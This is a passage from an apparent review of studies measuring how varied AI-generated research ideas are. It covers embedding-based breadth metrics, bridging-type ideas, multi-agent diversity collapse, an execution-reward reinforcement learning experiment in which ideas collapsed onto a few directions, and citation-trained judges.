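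Tang and Yang measured each idea's distance from the starting literature as the cosine distance between its embedding and the average embedding of the five seed papers. The mean distance was 0.322 for AI ideas and 0.410 for later human papers that cite at least one of the seeds. The AI ideas were closer to the seed papers in every field.

Coverage measures how many of the topics that people went on to study appear in a set of ideas. For each field and year, Tang and Yang listed the most frequent 10% of keywords in the following year's papers, then computed the share of that list found in the pooled keywords of all the AI ideas. The AI ideas covered 28.5%, compared with 36.5% for later human papers that were not used to make the list.

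| Framework | Breadth | Distance from seed papers | Coverage of next-year keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.546 | 0.265 | 33.1% |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 | 32.8% |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 | 23.4% |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 | 25.0% |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 | 28.2% |
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 | 36.5% |

Agent Laboratory's proposals were the farthest from the seed papers but had the lowest breadth, so greater distance from the literature need not mean wider exploration. Its prompt may explain both results, because it calls for "what machine learning models to use and implement" in every field, including sociology and chemistry. Proposals that add machine learning to whatever the seed papers discuss would be far from those papers and similar to one another. Tang and Yang did not test this explanation.

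The distance comparison also favors the human papers, because a later paper counts if it cites just one of the five seed papers, perhaps only for a dataset, whereas the agents had to start from all five.

Coverage has a similar problem with timing. The human papers came out in the same year as the keywords on the list, while an agent reading papers from 2020 had to predict the vocabulary of 2021. The models' training data may have included later papers, which would have helped them, so Tang and Yang consider the gap a conservative estimate. Coverage also depends on the size of the pool. GPT-5.4 covered only 7.3%, but the human papers matched to its small sample covered only 14.2%. Most importantly, the list contains popular topics, so an idea that opened a neglected direction would not add to coverage. A low score therefore doesn't show that the agents lack unusual ideas.

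Tang and Yang also had a model compare each idea's research question and methods with those of its seed papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a new question, while 90.4% had a new method, though some of the new methods were recombinations of old ones. Most ideas therefore stayed within the directions of their seed papers if a direction is defined by its question, but not if it is defined by its method. Three language models repeated the labeling, and all three agreed on about three-quarters of the ideas.

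### The size of the breadth gap

The gap of 0.045 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.042 to 0.049, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the interval is narrow because the sample is large, and how much the gap matters in practice is much less certain.

Mean pairwise distance is a weak indicator of the number of research directions. If the human papers in an area fell into 20 equally common directions, with a distance of 0.20 between papers in the same direction and 0.62 between papers in different ones, the mean would be 0.599. With the same distances but only six or seven directions, the mean would be about 0.554. It would also be about 0.554 with all 20 directions if the distance between directions were 0.573 instead of 0.62. The reported gap could therefore reflect the loss of two-thirds of the directions, or smaller distances between directions with none lost.

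The 7.5% gap is small compared with other influences on the same kind of measure. In product-idea experiments by Terwiesch and colleagues, changing only how GPT-4o was prompted shifted its mean distance far more, although the task and embedding model were different. GPT-5.4 had a larger gap than the smaller models, with a breadth of 0.518, 11% lower than the 0.585 for its matched papers. However, one model tested on one year of seed papers is too little evidence to conclude that stronger models produce a narrower range of ideas.

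The study's design also limits how narrow the ideas could look. Each pairing of a framework and a model produced one idea per seed set, and the average area had about 74 seed sets. Breadth in this study is therefore mostly diversity across prompts, much of which comes from differences between the seed papers. A generator could score well here and still repeat itself heavily when given one prompt thousands of times, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the 4,000-idea study.

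### Papers by many authors against ideas from one model

Whether published papers are a fair baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to know how research would change if scientists adopted one generator should compare its ideas with the work of many authors, because that is what it would replace. The same comparison cannot show that a model has a narrower range than a single scientist, because many authors together are more varied than any one of them. Reviewers also tend to reject work that closely resembles an earlier paper, and the AI ideas did not go through this filter.

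The way the agents received their material may also narrow their ideas. An idea that draws on five papers tends to fall somewhere between them, and such midpoints are closer together than the papers themselves. Suppose papers in the same seed set have an average similarity of 0.6, and papers from different sets in the area have an average similarity of 0.401, which corresponds to the human breadth of 0.599. The sum of a set's five unit vectors then has a squared length of 5 + 20 × 0.6 = 17, and the dot product of two such sums is 25 × 0.401, or about 10. The cosine between the centers of two sets is therefore about 10/17, or 0.59.

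An author who always proposed the exact midpoint of five papers would thus have a breadth of 0.41. The agents' breadth of 0.554 is much closer to the papers' 0.599, so the agents did more than average their sources. But scientists who had to base each proposal on the same five abstracts might also score below 0.599, and the comparison has no such control group.

### The same kind of idea on different topics

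*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* comes closer to a matched comparison. It covers 11,683 published papers, about half from three machine learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model identified the earlier works (about six on average) that most directly shaped its idea. Nine models each proposed an idea from the titles and abstracts of those works, so each human idea has nine AI counterparts drawn from the same earlier works.

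The study gives each idea two labels, each with seven options, instead of measuring the distance between ideas. The first label describes the gap that motivates the research: a contradiction, a missing explanation, overly narrow assumptions, missing evidence, disconnected lines of work, a risk of failure, or a shortage of resources. The second describes the type of method: synthesis of separate lines of work, extension to broader conditions, protection against failure, formal derivation, empirical measurement, construction of a tool or system, or optimization.

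Only 12.1% of the human ideas aimed to connect disconnected lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% for the nine models. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. The study measures how evenly ideas are spread over the types using normalized entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum, log 7. For gaps, human ideas scored 0.926 and the models scored between 0.550 and 0.758. For methods, human ideas scored 0.920 and the models scored between 0.723 and 0.879.

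Raising 7 to the power of the normalized entropy gives an effective number of types. The table shows this number for the human ideas and five of the models, and lists the two most overused types separately for machine learning (ML) and *Nature Communications* (NC).

| Source | Bridging gap, ML / NC | Synthesis method, ML / NC | Effective gap types, of 7 | Effective method types, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
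| Human papers | 14% / 10% | 7% / 3% | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% / 35% | 42% / 13% | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% / 35% | 36% / 11% | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72% / 38% | 47% / 11% | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% / 24% | 60% / 16% | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82% / 45% | 51% / 11% | 2.9 | 4.2 |

These differences are much larger than the 7.5% gap in breadth, but the two results are compatible. Suppose an agent proposes ten ideas on ten topics, such as batteries, supply chains and protein structure, and each idea combines two existing lines of work. Embeddings depend strongly on subject matter, so the ideas would be about as far apart as ten human papers on the same topics. They would also count as ten directions, because they share neither a question nor a specific method. But all ten are the same kind of idea, so the effective number of kinds is 1. The study therefore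 shows that the agents use a narrow range of research moves, which does not mean that they pursue few directions.

The study had GPT-5.4-mini reduce each idea to one sentence without its subject matter, then grouped the sentences by their main verb. "Integrate" and related verbs accounted for 34% of the ideas from two of the models and 2% of the human ideas. The human ideas were about ten times as likely to propose replacing a component of an existing method (9.1% against 0.9%). Nearly half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were about bridging, even though its ideas scored slightly better than the human ones for naming a precise bottleneck and avoiding generic phrasing.

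The task may encourage bridging. The prompt describes the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas" and gives it several papers at once. When the study replaced "synthesizing" with more neutral terms, the share of bridging ideas fell from 50% to 45% for Qwen3-8B but rose from 52% to 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The wording is therefore not the main cause, but the neutral prompt still asked for one idea based only on the listed papers, which encourages a model to connect them. The human authors may have started from a failed experiment or a problem they wanted to solve, and only later cited the works on the list.

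Giving the models more detailed material did not make their ideas more like people's. On a sample of 1,000 papers, summaries of the full texts raised the share of bridging ideas from 46% to 55% for Qwen3-8B and from 49% to 52% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the full set, letting the models reason before they answered raised the share to 71% for Qwen3-8B and 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The labels may also be unreliable, because GPT-5.4-mini assigned them and was also one of the nine models. Two of the study's authors checked 150 labels and mostly agreed with them (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84 for gaps and 0.81 for methods), but they saw the model's labels while judging, which probably raised the agreement. Labeling errors could more easily explain a small difference in entropy than a rise from 12% to about 50%. The human baseline again pools the work of thousands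 of teams, each of which may have a narrow range of ideas.

This study also casts doubt on the finding that AI ideas stay closer to their sources. It scored each idea on how close it was to the center of the earlier works and how evenly it resembled all of them. Human ideas were at least as close to their sources as the models' ideas, scoring 1.47 compared with 1.42 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 1.33 for Qwen3-8B. This is probably because the study chose the earlier works for having shaped the human idea, whereas Tang and Yang required only a citation to one of five seed papers.

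### Several generators instead of one

Tang and Yang found that using several generators produced more varied ideas than using one, but less variety than in human papers. The average distance between ideas in the same research area was 0.554 within a single framework, 0.570 between different models and 0.572 between different frameworks, compared with 0.599 for human papers.

By a rough estimate from these figures, mixing frameworks closes about a third of the gap with human papers. In an equal mix of five frameworks, about one pair of ideas in five comes from the same framework, so the mean distance is 0.2 × 0.554 + 0.8 × 0.572 = 0.568. That is 5% below the human papers, compared with 7.5% for a single framework. The field-by-field results give a similar gap, averaging about 0.031 when weighted by the number of areas in each field.

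One seed set shows how much the ideas from different frameworks can overlap. Its five papers are about learning from graphs, and they include one method based on random walks and another based on polynomials. When five frameworks used the same model, four produced ideas involving random walks, and four produced ideas involving polynomials. The five ideas were named PolyWalker, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN, AdaptiveWalk-GNN and GraphMamba. Although the frameworks follow very different procedures, their ideas mostly recombine the same elements.

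Different models also produce similar ideas. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Qwen3-8B's and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ideas for the same set of earlier works had an average cosine similarity of 0.83, while the human idea had a similarity of 0.72 to Qwen's and 0.78 to DeepSeek's. Some of the similarity between the models may come from a shared writing style.

Similar findings exist outside research. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, cite *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang, Chai and colleagues, as evidence that different language models often give similar answers to the same open-ended prompt. In their own test, 66 models each listed ten unusual uses for a brick. Answers from 240 people still fell well outside the common clusters of ideas more often than the models' answers did. The 66 models are a much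 more varied source than most laboratories would use, but listing uses for a brick is a very different task from writing a research proposal.

Letting agents talk to one another can reduce variety further. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a topic and write a joint research proposal. For each setting, they ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, mainly with DeepSeek-V3, and measured the proposals' diversity using the Vendi score. Groups of agents playing junior researchers without a leader scored 8.08, while groups playing experts from different disciplines scored 4.65. A language model rated the experts' proposals higher for quality, at 8.50 against 7.88 on a ten-point scale.

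Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to deference and pressure to agree. When all the agents spoke as equals, senior roles produced more varied proposals than junior ones, so seniority alone does not explain it. Larger groups helped little, because the score per agent fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven, and the total score rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Discussions started with much more variety when agents wrote down their own ideas first.

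Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure of the interaction matters more than the limits of the model. Their experiments with DeepSeek-V3 support this, since its scores differed greatly between groups. Their GPT-5.1 results give less support, because its proposals stayed in the same narrow region across the roles and group structures they tried. They acknowledge that a model's own tendencies can limit diversity in ways that better organization does not overcome. Mixing DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in one group did not change which structures produced the most varied proposals.

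A laboratory would probably get more varied ideas from separate runs with different models than from a large committee of agents. The evidence suggests that running different models separately reduces overlap among the ideas but doesn't eliminate it.

### Whether the missing ideas are good

A narrower range of ideas would do little harm if the ideas that agents miss were mostly bad. Moon and colleagues tested this by checking whether human responses were worse when they fell in "blind spots", the regions that AI responses rarely reach. They scored each human response against a panel of 120 responses that GPT-5-mini wrote to the same prompt. The score is higher the farther the human response is from dense clusters of AI responses and the less it fits any single cluster.

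The three tasks were writing college admissions essays, listing unusual uses for objects, and advising a student whose roommate steals food from their workplace, so none asked for research ideas. Across nine outcomes, responses deeper in the blind spots did better on five and about the same on four. An essay one standard deviation deeper in the blind spots had a creativity rating 0.33 standard deviations higher, and its author had slightly better college grades (0.05). For the roommate problem, originality rose by 0.20 standard deviations according to human raters, but overall quality barely changed (0.02).

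The result for quality is probably the most relevant to research, and it suggests that the missing responses are only as good as the others. The essays are weaker evidence because they all came from students who had been admitted and enrolled, which kept many of the worst unusual essays out of the sample, and because a language model trained on expert ratings scored their creativity. The product ideas that GPT-4 missed, by contrast, tended to interest buyers less. The value of unusual ideas therefore seems to depend on the task, and neither the essays nor the product ideas settle the question for research.

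As an indirect check, Tang and Yang scored each AI idea by the citations of the 20 most similar human papers, adjusted for research area and year. The average was 0.387, compared with 0.492 for the later human papers. The comparison is uneven because the human figure uses the papers' own citations, while the AI figure uses those of similar papers. Similar papers are also a poor guide, since the score's correlation with actual citations was only 0.16 when Tang and Yang tested it on human papers. GPT-5.4's ideas scored about as high as the human papers matched to them, even though its breadth was the lowest of the five models.

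Making a generator's ideas more unusual may not make them more valuable. Moon and colleagues found that human responses that reached beyond the common clusters received clearly higher creativity scores from automatic raters. For AI responses, this relationship was close to zero for essays, weak for the roommate problem and slightly negative for uses of objects.

### Whether preference optimization is responsible

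None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference optimization, because they compare finished AI systems with people. The prompts and the choice of papers may also explain part of the gaps. Chen and colleagues report that models trained more heavily to follow human preferences produced less varied proposals. But they compared different models instead of checkpoints of one model, and those models also differ in their training data and design.

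Co-Scientist offers weak evidence that selecting ideas by preference, without training on those preferences, need not narrow their range. In its tournament, a model chooses between hypotheses on novelty, significance, feasibility and testability. Co-Scientist's ideas had a breadth of 0.563, slightly more than the zero-shot baseline's 0.546. However, the framework also searches for papers and revises its hypotheses, which could hide a narrowing effect of the tournament. Unlike training, the tournament also leaves the generator unchanged, so a winning idea in one run doesn't make similar ideas more likely in the next.

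## A generator trained on the results of its own experiments

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an idea generator on an execution reward and compared its ideas before and after training. This reward comes from implementing an idea and measuring the result of the experiment. Because no scientist's opinion enters the reward, the study tests whether a generator can collapse onto a few directions with no consensus to follow. Three of the researchers had also written the 2024 study of 4,000 generated ideas.

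### From an idea to a reward

Si and colleagues built an automated executor that takes an idea in plain English and returns a score. A language model receives the idea and a working baseline program, then writes ten versions of the necessary code changes. If a version does not fit the program, the model receives the error log and can revise that version up to twice. The first version that fits goes to a scheduler, which finds free graphics processors (GPUs) and starts the experiment.

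The generator worked on two tasks. In the pretraining task, it proposed ways to improve a program that trains a language model with 124 million parameters on web text. Each experiment ran for 25 minutes, and the reward was 1 divided by the final validation loss, a measure of prediction error. In the mathematics task, it proposed improvements to GRPO, the same algorithm that was training the generator. Each experiment used the modified algorithm to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the reward was that model's best accuracy on validation problems. On both tasks, an idea that failed to produce a result received zero reward.

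The generator was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it states an idea. Each task had a single prompt, which contained the baseline code and a request to improve it. In each round of training, or epoch, the model wrote 256 ideas for the mathematics task or 128 for the pretraining task, and the executor tried them all. Each pretraining experiment needed eight GPUs, so running all 128 in parallel took 1,024.

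### A higher average but no better best idea

Average reward rose on both tasks. The best reward in each batch fluctuated with no clear upward trend.

| | Mathematics task | Pretraining task |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per epoch | 256 | 128 |
| Average reward at the start | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.343 (after 40 epochs) | 0.246 (after 68 epochs) |
| Reward of the unmodified baseline | 0.480 | 0.307 |
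| Best reward found by a separate search | 0.694 | 0.318 |

Si and colleagues consider the best reward more important than the average, because one breakthrough is worth more to science than many safe ideas. The best reward showed a flat trend during training, but the maximum of a batch is noisy, so the best ideas may have become slightly better or slightly worse.

The loss of variety is clearest on the pretraining task. Si and colleagues read the samples and noticed two recurring ideas. One replaces RMSNorm with LayerNorm, a different way of rescaling the values inside a network. The other averages the model's parameters over successive checkpoints, with more weight on recent ones. Before training, 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch (40%) proposed one of these. At epoch 68, 119 did (93%).

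These counts imply that the effective number of directions at the end was at most 2.9, even if the 119 ideas were split evenly between the two directions and each of the other nine had a direction to itself. At the start, it could have been anywhere from about 2 to 35, because Si and colleagues did not sort the other 77 ideas. The fall was therefore large unless those 77 were nearly all alike. Choosing the two categories after seeing the results tends to exaggerate their growth, but it cannot explain why 93% of the final ideas belong to two directions.

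The generator's reasoning also became much shorter on both tasks, while the ideas themselves stayed about the same length. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, by contrast, grew longer during reinforcement learning. To see why the generator's reasoning shrank, Si and colleagues ranked the ideas from each of the first 20 epochs by the length of the reasoning behind them. The 30% with the longest reasoning produced working experiments less often than the 30% with the shortest. Si and colleagues suggest that long reasoning tends to lead to complex ideas, which are harder to implement, so a generator can raise its average reward by reasoning less and proposing simple ideas.

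Checkpoint averaging, one of the two surviving ideas, was useful. The best solution that the separate search found for the pretraining task also uses it, along with several other changes. The generator, however, had stopped producing ideas that could be combined with it.

### A reward that mostly measures whether the code runs

The numbers in the table support this explanation and suggest that the choice of reward made the problem worse. On the pretraining task, an idea that runs and matches the baseline gets a reward of 0.307, and the best idea in the study gets 0.318, a gain of 0.011. A failed idea gets zero, a loss about 27 times as large as that gain.

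Suppose a generator can propose either a safe idea that always runs and matches the baseline, or an ambitious one that sometimes fails but otherwise does as well as the best idea in the study. The ambitious idea gets a higher average reward only if it runs at least 96% of the time. On the mathematics task, where good ideas can raise the reward much further, it needs to run only 69% of the time. The reward should therefore favor safe ideas less strongly on that task, but Si and colleagues report no count of directions for it, so it is unclear whether the generator collapsed as far.

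The increase in average reward may also reflect better execution more than better ideas. If every working idea had only matched the baseline, the averages would mean that 63% of ideas ran at the start and 80% at the end on the pretraining task, and 53% and 71% on the mathematics task. Si and colleagues convert the pretraining averages into validation losses of 5.150 and 4.066, but these are reciprocals of averages that include zeros for ideas that failed to run, so they do not describe a typical working experiment.

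The feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe, in which common outputs become more common, could also explain these counts. The two ideas were easy to implement, but they also made up 40% of the output before training. To separate the two causes, someone would need to check what happened to ideas that were just as easy to implement but initially rare.

The choice of explanation affects what to fix. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) turned this study into a test question about which research direction should come next. The paper counts improving the execution agent, so that complex ideas can run, as the correct answer. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 instead chose to change the learning objective, because over 90% of ideas already ran in part of the study.

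The choice of executor clearly matters. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas for the mathematics task, 84% ran, but when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas, only 42% did. A score of zero can therefore reflect the executor's coding more than the quality of the idea. Better execution would probably change which ideas survive more than how many do. Even if every idea ran, the generator might still lose variety, because GRPO can magnify small differences in score and concentrate the generator on one direction.

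### Why the average and the best part ways

Average and best reward can conflict even when no code fails. Suppose ideas in a safe direction always score 0.6, while ideas in a risky one score 0.9 a tenth of the time and 0.2 otherwise. The risky direction averages 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, less than half the safe direction's average, so training on average reward favors the safe direction.

A laboratory that tests many ideas and keeps the best one would instead prefer risky ideas. The chance that 20 risky ideas include at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, so their expected best score is 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.2, or about 0.81. The best score from 20 safe ideas is still 0.6.

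| Ideas tested | Expected best, all safe | Expected best, all risky | Expected best, one safe and the rest risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 128 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last column shows the value of a mixed set. One safe idea guarantees a score of 0.6. More copies of it add nothing to that score, but average reward counts each copy in full.

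GRPO can make the risky direction disappear even when one of its ideas succeeds. Take a group with ten safe ideas and ten risky ones, of which one succeeds. GRPO calculates each idea's credit by subtracting the group's average reward, here 0.435, and dividing by the standard deviation. Each safe idea gets a credit of about +0.74, the successful risky idea +2.09 and each failed one −1.06. The credits of the ten risky ideas add up to −7.4, so if the ten have much in common, the update makes all of them less likely, including ideas like the one that succeeded.

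This argument assumes that the generator cannot tell which risky ideas will succeed. If success depends on a recognizable feature of the text, training can teach the generator to write only ideas with that feature, which improves both the average idea and the best one. The conflict between improving the average and improving the best is greatest when success depends on luck or on facts that only an experiment can reveal, as it often does in research.

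The effect on the best idea also depends on the number of attempts. *REI* (2026), which also trained an idea generator with GRPO, found that both the mean reward and the best of eight rose on the training task. This is compatible with a flat maximum over 128 or 256 ideas, because a higher average helps more when there are few attempts. In the example above, all-safe ideas do at least as well as all-risky ones only up to eight attempts.

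The gains in *REI* did not carry over to other tasks. When the study grouped methods into families, GRPO improved results for the most common families and worsened them for the less common ones. The wording stayed varied while the variety of methods collapsed, and rebalancing the training examples across method categories made little difference. *REI* therefore offers some support for the view that training favors what is already common, although the best of a small sample did improve.

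### A search that leaves the generator unchanged

Si and colleagues got much better results when they used the same executor to guide an evolutionary search. The search keeps a record of every idea and its score, and puts some of them into the next prompt, without changing the generator's parameters. At first, half of the new ideas are variants that combine the strengths of earlier ideas that beat the baseline. For the other half, the generator is shown a random sample of past ideas and told to propose something completely different. The share of variants then grows with each epoch.

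Within ten epochs, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics task from the baseline's 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. On the pretraining task, its best solution cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, still far slower than the human record of 2.1 minutes.

The search tested 500 ideas per model on the mathematics task and 800 on the pretraining task, whereas reinforcement learning tested about 10,000 and 9,000. The search also has an advantage in finding a single best idea, because an excellent idea stays in the record even if the generator never proposes it again.

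The comparison does not show that search beats reinforcement learning, because the search used Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, all much stronger than the Qwen3-30B model used for reinforcement learning. A fair test would run both methods on the same model. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a dissertation by one of the study's authors, covers search in the main text and moves the reinforcement learning to an appendix. It repeats the original figures, so it is not a replication.

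Search can become repetitive too. Claude 4.5 Sonnet discovered early that a simpler training objective worked better than standard GRPO. It found its best solution at epoch 2 and kept exploiting the same discovery in every later epoch. GPT-5 also stopped improving early, and only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas throughout the search. Si and colleagues sorted the ideas into changes of settings and changes of algorithm, but did not count how many directions the ideas covered. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that improve a program by editing its code. The agents edit varied lines but increasingly try the same kind of change.

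### Three attempts to prevent the collapse

Si and colleagues tried three changes to the training, all on the mathematics task, and stopped each one early when they saw no clear gain.

The first change added randomly chosen ideas from the previous epoch, with their results, to the prompt. This gives reinforcement learning a record of past results, as in evolutionary search, and makes the prompt vary between epochs. Rewards did not improve noticeably in the early epochs.

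The second gave the generator a bonus of up to 0.3 for the number of tokens in its reasoning and idea. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward did not rise. The bonus could be larger than the generator's initial average accuracy reward, and the generator could earn it by padding. If the reasoning is short only because the ideas are simple, lengthening it does not make the ideas more ambitious.

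The third was a penalty for similarity to the previous epoch's ideas, measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Similarity between epochs stayed steady, and the accuracy reward generally rose, but not much faster than in the main run.

This result is more encouraging than "failed" suggests, because the penalty partly worked if the generator received about as much reward as before without becoming more repetitive. However, shared tokens measure only similarity in wording, and rewarding textual variety did not preserve the number of approaches in Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiments. This penalty also compared ideas only with those from the previous epoch, so it did nothing to stop a whole batch from proposing the same new idea at once.

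None of the three modified runs shows whether its change would have prevented the collapse, in which the count rose from 51 to 119. That count came from the other task, at epoch 68, and Si and colleagues don't report a count of directions for the modified runs. Later work has tried more direct corrections to the reward.

### Whether variety helps research agents

A narrow generator is a problem only if the missing variety would have led to better results. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) studies this using MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions in which an agent can win a medal by scoring well against past human entrants. The paper analyzes 11,000 attempts by agents built on six language models. It measures variety by recording the type of model the agent planned to train in each of up to five initial ideas per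 attempt, then computing the entropy of those types.

Agents with more varied plans won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. This is weak evidence that variety caused the wins, because stronger models may be better at both planning varied approaches and winning medals. The agents fell into two clusters. Those built on o3 and two GPT-OSS models planned an average of 3.5 types of model per attempt and won more medals, while those built on three weaker models planned 2.8.

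Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with DeepSeek-R1 on 22 of the competitions, using two agent designs and ten runs of each. They compared the usual prompts, which encouraged variety, with modified prompts that asked for similar ideas. With the modified prompts, the share of competitions in which an agent planned at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% in one design and from 47.0% to 38.6% in the other.

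Much of this benefit came from avoiding failed code. About half of the decline in medals came from two competitions on converting written text to its spoken form. In those competitions, the agents with similar ideas repeatedly tried to train the same model, T5, and ran out of time. The more varied agents sometimes made the same mistake but had other plans to fall back on. Here variety protected against a single point of failure, as it did in the mixed set of safe and risky ideas. It is harder to tell from these results whether variety also leads to better discoveries.

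Besides changing variety, the modified prompts left out the normal prompts' instruction to start with a simple idea and make later ones more complex. Some of the lost medals may therefore come from agents that no longer tried something simple first. In a separate test, Audran-Reiss and colleagues varied the sampling temperature from 0.05 to 2, and the medal rate stayed between 44% and 46%. They suspect that temperature also affects how well an agent writes code, which could hide a benefit from variety.

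More recent evidence points the other way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in small language models. For each of ten problems, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, which Chen and colleagues sorted into seven to ten families per problem. They found no correlation across problems between how broadly the agents explored and how well they succeeded.

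Scores kept rising while variety declined slightly. The entropy of the method families was about half its maximum throughout, which is equivalent to about three equally common families. Chen and colleagues note that scores reached about 80% of their final value in the first quarter of a run, which they call its exploratory phase. But almost any search makes its easiest improvements first, and variety was only slightly higher early on than later, so this does not show that exploration caused the early gains.

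The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Chen and colleagues compared runs on different problems without changing the agents' variety, so differences in difficulty could hide a real benefit from variety. Their agents may also have needed variety less, since they could reuse code that others had already tested. Variety seems to help most when an agent often fails to carry out its favorite idea. It should matter less for agents that are better at programming, unless the favorite idea is scientifically wrong.

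### One prompt, one small model

The execution-reward experiment is the most direct evidence so far that training on a research reward can remove research directions, because it compares the same generator on the same prompt at different points in training. However, it covers only one model, with 30 billion parameters, and Si and colleagues note that a lack of variety in that model before training may have contributed to the loss. More of a stronger generator's ambitious ideas might run reliably, which would make training less likely to remove them.

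Using a single prompt per task probably matters even more, because a generator can then raise its reward by memorizing one good answer. Training on thousands of topics would make this harder, although the generator could still learn a few methods that work for almost every topic. Each run had only one topic, so the experiment cannot show whether ideas would remain varied across topics.

Both tasks also had a quick numerical test and a baseline to beat. Si and colleagues did not check whether the winning ideas would help larger models or work on other data, so even the best reward is an imperfect measure of scientific value.

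A research preference model would create different incentives. It scores a proposal without running it, so an ambitious idea isn't penalized if its code would fail, and may even score higher for sounding sophisticated. The generator's bias toward easily implemented ideas might then disappear or reverse. Raising the average reward would still conflict with raising the best reward if scientists disagree sharply about risky proposals, since an idea that a few love and most reject has a low average score.

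## Generators trained on models of what scientists cite and favor

The generator in the execution experiment lost most of its directions even though no scientist's opinion entered its reward. Three systems from 2026 put scientists' preferences into the reward, as citations or ratings, so they are the most relevant to whether such preferences narrow a generator. Their published results measure how much judges like the ideas but not how varied the ideas are. However, their rewards and example ideas give some indication of where variety could be lost and whether the evaluations would have detected it.

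### A judge that learns from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use citations as a measure of how the scientific community judges a paper. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million preprints posted through 2024. The two papers in each pair come from the same subfield and have similar dates. Without this matching, a judge could do well just by learning that older papers and papers in large fields collect more citations. The more cited paper in each pair leads by at least 8 citations and at least 30%. Physics accounts for 83% of the pairs and computer science for about 10%.

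They then used GRPO to train language models to read the two titles and abstracts, reason about them and name the more cited paper, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They tested the resulting model, Scientific Judge, on every pair in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the score of a version with 4 billion parameters from 58.1% to 77.3%, and that of a version with 30 billion from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%.

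The smaller judge also reached 80.9% on papers from 2025. On submissions to ICLR, the machine learning conference, it picked the paper with the better review scores 79.4% of the time. Citations and reviewers' opinions therefore overlap. However, this test was fairly easy because it used only the top and bottom tenth of submissions by rating. On biology preprints, a field absent from its training data, the smaller judge scored only 56.3%, three points above the untrained model.

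### A reward for beating seven other ideas

Tong and colleagues used the smaller judge to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker, in versions with 4 and 30 billion parameters. The generator reads the title and abstract of a seed paper and writes the title and abstract of a follow-up study. Its instructions are to aim for high potential impact, and it may move to other tasks, other fields or entirely new problems. Training used 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025.

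For each seed paper, the generator writes eight ideas. The judge compares every idea with the other seven, making 28 comparisons. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and GRPO turns these win rates into credits. If the judge ranks the eight ideas consistently, the win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of one-seventh, with the best idea getting a credit of +1.53 and the worst −1.53.

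These credits are the same whether the eight ideas differ greatly or only in a few words, because every comparison has a loser. If the judge chooses at random between similar ideas, the credits cancel over many groups, but a slight, consistent preference adds up. Suppose four ideas belong to direction A and four to direction B, and the judge picks A over B 60% of the time. If its choices are otherwise random, each A idea gets an average credit of about +0.3 and each B idea about −0.3.

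The KL penalty has a weight of only 0.001 and does little to counter this pressure, so a long run could make the 60% preference nearly unanimous. The actual run made a single pass through the seed papers at a low learning rate, so it probably stopped well short of that.

Scientific Thinker trains on each seed paper only once, so it can raise its reward only by learning something that works on papers it has not yet seen. It could learn to identify more accurately what each paper leaves open, or it could learn a formula that suits almost any paper.

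### What the win rates measured

To test the generator, Tong and colleagues took 200 other papers from the same months and had the trained and untrained versions each propose one idea per paper. Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) then voted on which idea was better.

| Generator | Seed papers from January–July 2025 | Seed papers from August–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
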